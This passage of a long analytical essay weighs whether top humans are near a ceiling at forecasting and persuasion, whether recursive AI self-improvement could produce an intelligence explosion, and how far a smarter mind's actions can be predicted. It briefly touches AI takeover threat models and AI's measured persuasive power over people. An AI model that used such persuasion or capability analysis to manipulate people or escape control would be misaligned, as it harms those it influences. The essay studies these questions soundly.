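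It seems to have happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies (Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind) were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to score better than the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41 percent of the time. The test did not detect a difference, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

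Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply the same month. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes several objections:

- The human scores are two years old, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute also accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research by the company's founders found that teams consistently do better than individuals.
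- Many market questions aren't about the novel political situations that decision makers ask about. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.
- AI systems may be copying the market. Forecasters see a market price with each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

The point about teams matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams. A median of 39 separate forecasts has some of a team's advantages, but the forecasters couldn't correct each other. Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is only partly fair. It objects that a sports database could settle the Messi question, but the database, like an official election count, doesn't have the result when the forecaster has to answer. However, a tie on questions about footballers is poor evidence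 that there would be a tie on questions about wars and elections.

### Beating the market price

Copying is easier to check, because anyone can calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) did this with ForecastBench's published data from August. The benchmark converts adjusted Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect.

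| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| Standard AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| Standard AI models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price ten days later, when forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the standard models barely beat a forecaster who always says 50 percent, and even when given the price, they do worse than if they had just repeated it. Cassi's developers have said that an earlier version of their system compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if the two differed widely. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

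Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually, correcting for the number of tests because a few of so many forecasters would look good by luck. Of these, 442 did reliably worse than the market and none did reliably better. However, the test uses the later price, which reflects ten more days of news than the one in the prompt, so a forecaster could fail the test and still have improved on the price supplied. Even so, 204 of 273 entries on the published index did no better than copying the supplied price.

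Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to passing. Without the correction, both beat the market by more than luck would easily explain, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as the human standard, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for leading the same table.

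Other evidence on whether AI can beat markets is mixed. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, where an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market data. But Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. We are much more likely to hear about a winner like this than about the bots that lost, though luck alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that the advantage comes partly from diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. A human who could judge each bet just as well might not have time to find most of them.

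### Live contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by recruiting people for new questions each season. In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters compete with the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, hides the professionals' forecasts from them, and combines each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

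| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons was too small to distinguish from luck. With only 99 shared questions in the spring, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, so a modest lead for either side could easily have gone unnoticed. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. AI has not yet refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. FutureEval is the closest match so far to the test that prediction needs, but an imperfect one, because its questions also cover matters such as how many cars Tesla will deliver.

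Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 5 September a bot won it, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

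The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, all settled within months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. De Neufville says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head comparisons, even though his own company's bot did well. A bot's victory shows that AI is now among the top forecasters, but it is much weaker evidence than a long series against a chosen team would be.

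Narayanan and Kapoor gave elections as their example, and November's US Senate races provided another test. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasters with the betting site Polymarket on 16 races. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win in Alaska, where counting continued. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The comparison included no AI, but it suggests that a market price can contain reducible error. The evidence is weaker than 16 independent results would be, because the superforecasters gained mainly by being more confident about Democrats in several states. If Republicans had done a little better everywhere, the same forecasts might have scored worse than Polymarket's in all those states.

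### Persuasion

Forecasting error has a mathematical minimum, but nobody has a formula for how far words can change a person's mind, and some people won't change theirs whatever they are told. The best available evidence on whether skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion therefore comes from comparing them directly with AI. A clear AI win would show that they are not, at least on the task tested.

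Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants discussed policy issues in writing with either an AI or a human, and the researchers measured how far the participants' attitudes moved compared with a control group. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a tournament among such workers, and 56 elite debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

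The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, choosing those they expected to defend most persuasively. The other human groups had to use the same issues. The debaters also received £30 an hour for research beforehand, on which they spent an average of eight hours, and a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation.

The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group (95 percent interval 6.8 to 9.7). The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (3.1 to 6.1), or about 12.9 in all, so the debaters achieved less than two thirds of what was possible in that setting. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

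These differences are large, and the debaters' training and preparation make it hard to call them weak opponents. But written conversation suits a language model, which can produce relevant facts immediately and without typing, and it prevents debaters from using their voice and presence. The experiment doesn't show whether AI would have the same lead in a meeting, or over someone the listener had trusted for years.

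The persuasion evidence contradicts the broader idea that the best humans are near the limit, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their two predictions as already false or soon to be. But telling a researcher that you now support a policy requires no sacrifice. The donations did cost money, but as with the £20 bonus, people may give to a good cause because they want to. "Three times as effective" could also describe a small absolute effect, such as a rise in donations from 20p to 60p.

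A direct test might give each participant £50 to keep and count how many hand it to a persuader, either an AI or an experienced salesperson. Participants would have to know that the money wouldn't go to charity and they would get nothing back. Higher stakes would be more informative, but researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves.

### What scores would reveal a ceiling

AI and people would tie at forecasting if both had reached the irreducible error, but also if AI were just passing the human level on its way up. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the two cases should begin to look different within a year, and that the evidence should be decisive after two. If AI scores level off near those of the best humans while AI keeps improving at other tasks, a ceiling becomes more likely. If AI scores keep rising, people were never close to a ceiling.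 In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

A small AI lead wouldn't refute the idea of a nearby ceiling, because the AI might only be better calibrated or more patient. A plateau wouldn't prove the idea either, because bots that depend on market prices could stop improving when the market does. Researchers should therefore also test them without the price. Scores measured against a market can also hide progress. As more bots bet, the price reflects more of their information, so a bot that improved as fast as the market would appear not to improve. Running one older AI system on every new set of questions would provide a steadier reference.

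There is also a test that doesn't require waiting for better AI. Two forecasters with the same information who had both reached the minimum error would give the same probabilities. If a human team says $a$, an AI team says $b$ and the outcome is $y$, the Brier score of their average is

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

If two teams have equal scores but their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.01 better than either team, so neither can have reached the lowest possible score. Results from FutureEval hint that this is true of professional forecasters and bots. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The two teams must have disagreed substantially on some questions, and scoring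 the average of their forecasts would show how much accuracy both were missing.

Contests with more questions would also help. At the spring's level of variation, reducing the margin of error from 3.6 points to one would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99. How far ahead the forecasts look matters too. Chaos limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics. An AI that could predict elections a year ahead as well as the best human teams do two months ahead would have a meaningful lead, even if both were equally good just before the vote.

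Questions about the effects of a decision, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, may have a different ceiling from questions about what will happen anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts there still thought AI was behind top superforecasters at such questions. The institute is now studying them with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

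The measure to watch for persuasion is how often AI gets people to give up something they want to keep, and whether that rate rises with each new model. If AI kept getting better at changing opinions but this rate stayed close to what skilled humans achieve, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right to treat self-interest as a separate barrier.

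## Whether one form of superintelligence would produce the others

A superintelligence might gain far more from building something better than itself than from forecasting or persuasion, where people may already be near the limit of what is possible. Bostrom's claim that the three forms have equal indirect reach depends on this ability to build, because a superintelligence of one form would have to build the other two.

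Some of these conversions look much easier than others. Whoever owns the chips that run one mind at 10,000 times human speed could probably use them to run thousands of minds at ordinary speed. The reverse is harder, because combining a thousand slow processors doesn't produce a fast one. Building a mind of higher quality is probably harder still, because it requires a design nobody has found yet. How soon a fast mind or a large collective would find that design depends on *recursive improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

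### Good and Chalmers

Good expected an intelligence explosion because each machine could design a better one, but the total improvement could still be small. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's argument therefore also needs a reason to expect that the gains would not shrink like this.

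David Chalmers offered one in 2010. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, summarise his argument as three predictions, each of which could fail if something intervenes:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI that surpasses most people, because developers will have an "extendible" method, one that produces more intelligent systems when they take it further.
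3. Soon after that there will be AI far above the human level.

The third prediction relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in the same proportion. If every machine can design a successor 10 percent better than itself, the gains compound, and the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as capable as the original. The thesis doesn't determine how long this takes, which would be 73 years at one generation a year and 17 months at one a week.

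As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things explained why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the two abilities don't always go together. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support.

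Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence but find it less outlandish than it sounds. It only has to hold for enough steps to get far above the human level. Each step could also take years of trial and error, or come about indirectly, through ideas given to human engineers. They also point out that if minds can only be ranked, "proportionate" has no meaning. Chalmers can avoid this problem by using a more measurable ability, such as training AI models, but he then has to show that other abilities would rise along with it.

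### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom uses the equation to show how an explosion could happen within two years. His dates follow from these assumptions:

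- Before the machine contributes anything, people put in a constant effort, and its intelligence $I$ doubles every 18 months. Constant effort is then producing larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as $1/I$.
- The machine then adds effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence. At the start, when $I = 1$, it contributes as much as the people do.

Total effort is then proportional to $1 + I$, and dividing by $1/I$ gives

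$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I\,(1+I), \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\ \text{per month}$$

The machine's intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, but nearly all the growth comes in the last month. After 17 months it is about 25 times as intelligent as it was at the start. Its intelligence passes a thousand times the starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only that.

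| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in all three cases, so someone watching only the early stages would find it hard to tell an explosion from a process that will take two thousand years.

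Bostrom bases his case for falling recalcitrance on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that this misreads history, because chip makers greatly increased their research effort over the period and doubling the number of transistors did not double intelligence. Bostrom also describes specific ways progress might become easy, such as simplifying the first brain emulation or giving a machine the whole Library of Congress to read. Thorstad finds several of these plausible as single improvements, but sees no reason to expect a long series of them.

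### The condition for acceleration

Economists' models of research make the disagreement more precise. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement will probably be harder to find. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If it yields exactly one, growth stays exponential, and if it yields less, growth slows.

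Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later one takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The research force has doubled by then, so the second doubling takes $12 \times 1.5/2 = 9$ months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes $12 \times 3/2 = 18$ months. In the long run, doubling the research input yields about 1.7 doublings of output in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

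| | Each doubling takes 1.5 times the research of the last | Each doubling takes 3 times the research of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third doubling | 7 months | 27 months |
| Tenth doubling | 27 days | 38 years |
| All ten (a thousandfold increase) | 45 months | 113 years |

If the pattern in the middle column continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within 48 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this could not happen, because growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between one AI system and its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. Designing and training a model will always take some time. If no doubling could take less than a month, efficiency in the example would eventually settle into doubling every month. According to the paper,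 growth of this kind is likely to speed up for a while, continue at a high steady rate and finally level off.

In many of these models, as in the example, research makes AI more efficient, so the chips can run more AI researchers or run them faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion and notes that it is not yet an explosion of intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, the models describe how a system might become a collective or speed superintelligence, but leave open whether it would also become a quality superintelligence.

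### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad thinks growth in machine intelligence would slow long before machines were vastly more intelligent than people. He first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. World population seemed to grow this way for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

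Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves become harder, whoever works on them.

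He is probably right about that, but falling productivity doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research yielded roughly five doublings of output. A research force that grew as fast as chip capacity would have kept well ahead of the rising difficulty. The drug figures seem much less favorable to the case for an explosion, though they partly reflect stricter approval rules.

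Thorstad's next two reasons, bottlenecks and physical limits, make it less likely that the research force could keep growing in step with the chips. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, as in Amdahl's law, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations that take time to build. Physical limits also come closer as technology advances. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These points count most against a feedback loop that depends on better hardware. Better software can make existing chips more useful without a new factory, although it too will have a limit.

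His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo, the usual rating for chess and Go, is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Recursive improvement depends on how much more research gets done with each step up in ability, which neither scale measures.

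### A shorter burst

Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers who reviewed Chalmers's argument, largely agrees with him in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable. He still thinks recursive improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do, by enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, which he wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, argues for taking the hypothesis more seriously than many recent critics have.

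A burst of progress can matter even if it doesn't accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to eventually bend any such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point it will slow.

AI companies can also spend their revenue on more chips, which creates a second, economic loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that the technological and economic loops reinforce each other, so together they might produce accelerating growth when neither could alone. The economic loop is slower because it requires selling products and building data centres.

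### The evidence in 2026

The most careful recent attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, and their estimate works roughly as follows:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, while research effort has also about tripled. One doubling of research has therefore yielded about one doubling of efficiency.
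2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. To keep up the pace without outside help, those seven points would have to triple research effort again. That works out at about 15 percent more research effort per point.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, which implies a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

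That conclusion is reasonable but fragile. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the self-reported figure would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average, so the recent rate could be higher. It would be 17 percent if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points.

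Other signs are mixed, and several come from companies with an interest in the answer. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain at only 1.4 to 2 times.

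A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a more direct view of AI research. People have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a highly tuned version and made only small contributions. This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers have observed that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

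An uneven loop could also stop early. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost cannot fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities that a computer can check, such as optimising code, than across all abilities. Such a loop could make AI much cheaper and faster while adding little to its judgement in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

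More accurate measurements would still describe only current systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises that whether growth explodes depends on returns at levels of ability that no system has reached, so the feedback loop might later strengthen or weaken enough to change the outcome.

### If the loop is weak

A weak loop would not stop one form of superintelligence from eventually building another, but it could make the process much slower. In the worked example, three doublings take 28 months with a strong loop and 57 months with a weak one, only about twice as long. Ten doublings take less than four years with a strong loop and 113 years with a weak one. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a fast human-like mind from one of much higher quality, so we can't say which comparison is closer to the truth.

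A superintelligence might also start with so much research capacity that it hardly needed the loop. A collective with a thousand times our capacity, even if it never grew, would complete nearly seven doublings in the time we need for one, assuming each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before. This is the best defence of Bostrom's claim that any form could create the others sooner than we can create the first. It assumes that a thousand times as many researchers do a thousand times as much research, but the need to run experiments and share equipment may prevent this.

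If the loop is weak and quality is many doublings away, which form came first would matter a great deal. A large collective of human-level AIs could become faster as engineers built better chips, but its ideas might stay at human level for decades. Vinge's dog would then be a problem for Bostrom's argument, because the feasibility of a fast mind would no longer imply that a wiser one would soon follow.

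## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than the predictor

Nobody knows how soon a fast mind would produce a wiser one, and Vinge doubted that anyone could foresee what would follow. In an account quoted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, he says he once tried to write a story about something like a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded". He still guessed, in the same essay, that a strongly superhuman mind would be a society of parts, some of them very competent.

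### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky refined Vinge's claim by separating what a smarter mind does from what it achieves. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning. *Vingean uncertainty* is the name for this combination, in which we become less sure of a program's next action and more sure of the result as the program gets stronger.

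A thought experiment on LessWrong compares the chess program Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that moves at random. Suppose a human opponent has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make and gives each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks each move with that same probability, so the opponent's forecast for the next move is identical for both programs. But the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the opponent missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

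The Elo rating system makes the prediction about the result exact. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't mention a single move. It can be trusted because chess meets four conditions:

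- Both players want to win, and everyone knows it.
- The rules fix what each player can do.
- The players start with equal material.
- The ratings come from many earlier games.

### Chess with pieces missing

In handicap chess, the two sides start with unequal material and the other conditions stay the same. An engine rated 1,000 Elo points above a human master should score 99.7 percent in normal games, but we can't use the Elo formula to predict its score when it starts without a rook, so we would have to find that out by playing the games.

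The Leela Chess Zero project runs bots that use neural networks trained to play with a handicap. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which a bot that started without a rook played people with an average rating of 2166. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot played at blitz speed. The bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. For decades, most players would have said that a master with an extra rook must win.

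Stronger players have had trouble too, at least in fast games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes Leela's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Starting with an extra rook instead of an extra knight helped Nakamura less than he expected. In March 2026, the project offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

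| The bot gives up | Speed | Opponents | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Classical | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
| A rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A queen for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | 14–20 |

Humans do much better against these bots when they have more time to think. At rook odds, the bot performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz, but Leela Chess Zero estimates that a human rated about 2400 would break even in a classical game. Very roughly, then, a grandmaster rated 2600 could expect to score 14 percent against it in blitz and 76 percent in a classical game. For knight odds, the estimated break-even rating in classical chess is about 2600. These estimates come from the bots' operator, and the one for knight odds is based on few games. The grandmaster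 Joel Benjamin won a classical match at knight odds, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close.

The bots win by keeping the position complicated until their opponents make mistakes. Against perfect play, a bot missing a rook would always lose. The size of the disadvantage that better thinking can overcome therefore depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes, and ratings from ordinary games don't show this.

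### Outside the game

Few real contests meet all four conditions. Goals may be unknown, though we can still infer some things without them. One example from LessWrong is a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently and that capable engineers designed them, without knowing what the machine was for. We would then have good evidence of the engineers' ability but would not know whether the machine was dangerous.

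Prediction is harder still when there are no fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it can only make legal moves. A program with an email account and money to spend has many more options. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain. We can still rule some things out in fields we know well, such as a chemist turning lead into gold by an ordinary chemical reaction, however clever the chemist is.

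Competitors rarely start with equal resources. A new AI system competing with a government might begin far behind, and there have been too few such contests to measure how much that disadvantage matters. In fields with repeated trials, such as trading shares or finding flaws in software, past results can support a forecast much as an Elo rating does in chess, but no such record exists for taking over a country's economy.

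### Existence proofs

When no skill ratings are available, one way to predict an ability is to find something that already has it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls past claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go. Humans could already do both, which was a good reason to expect that machines could too, and they since have.

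The method has failed when used to predict a date. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control that release within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity. The Sun holds its fuel together with its own gravity, which engineers cannot reproduce.

An existence proof can support the claim that something is possible, but not when it will happen or how much it will cost. It also applies only to abilities that something already has. The human brain is an existence proof of human-level intelligence, but there is no existence proof of superintelligence.

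Yudkowsky and Soares try to extend the method by combining two things that exist, human thought and the speed of transistors. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if simulating each firing of a neuron took a thousand transistor operations in a row. They don't claim to know how many operations a real simulation would take. The calculation makes a speed superintelligence look physically possible, but it doesn't do the same for a mind of higher quality.

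### Extending a trend

Extrapolation can support a more specific claim, with a number and a date. It has worked best in AI with *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's error to the computing power, data and model size used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final error at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

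The same report describes a skill that the researchers could not predict, even though they could predict GPT-4's average error on text. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors. Genewein and colleagues similarly find that scaling laws are highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

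The Epoch Capabilities Index has also followed a steady trend recently. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend pointed to about 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. But the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given about 153 for September 2026, roughly a year's progress too low.

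METR measures something closer to work, a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR therefore couldn't reliably tell whether the trend continued or slowed down beyond that point.

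Even before the tasks ran out, the forecast depended heavily on which years people used. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. METR later corrected the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in two years | From 16 hours to |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 times | About five working weeks |
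| 89 days | 295 times | More than two working years |

Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty grows so quickly under exponential growth that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

### Scores and abilities in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a score can change. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent when it released the games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

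Measured in percentages, almost all of the improvement came in the second period. Measured as odds of success, the scores doubled about one and a half times a month in both periods, so a sudden jump on one scale can be steady progress on another. However, three scores from different models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have drawn one in March, when only the first score existed.

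The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of low benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how much experts underestimate what AI will do outside benchmarks.

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score wouldn't settle that, partly because the score also depends on the software used with the model. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with different software that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed. An employer would use different software from either of these, which might bring out more or less of the model's ability.

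The usefulness of a model that succeeds half the time also depends on how easily people can check its work, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each at the limit of the model's time horizon, and a failure at any of them ruins the project. The model would complete about one project in a thousand. If someone could spot each failure and have the model try that task again, it would finish the project after about twenty task attempts.

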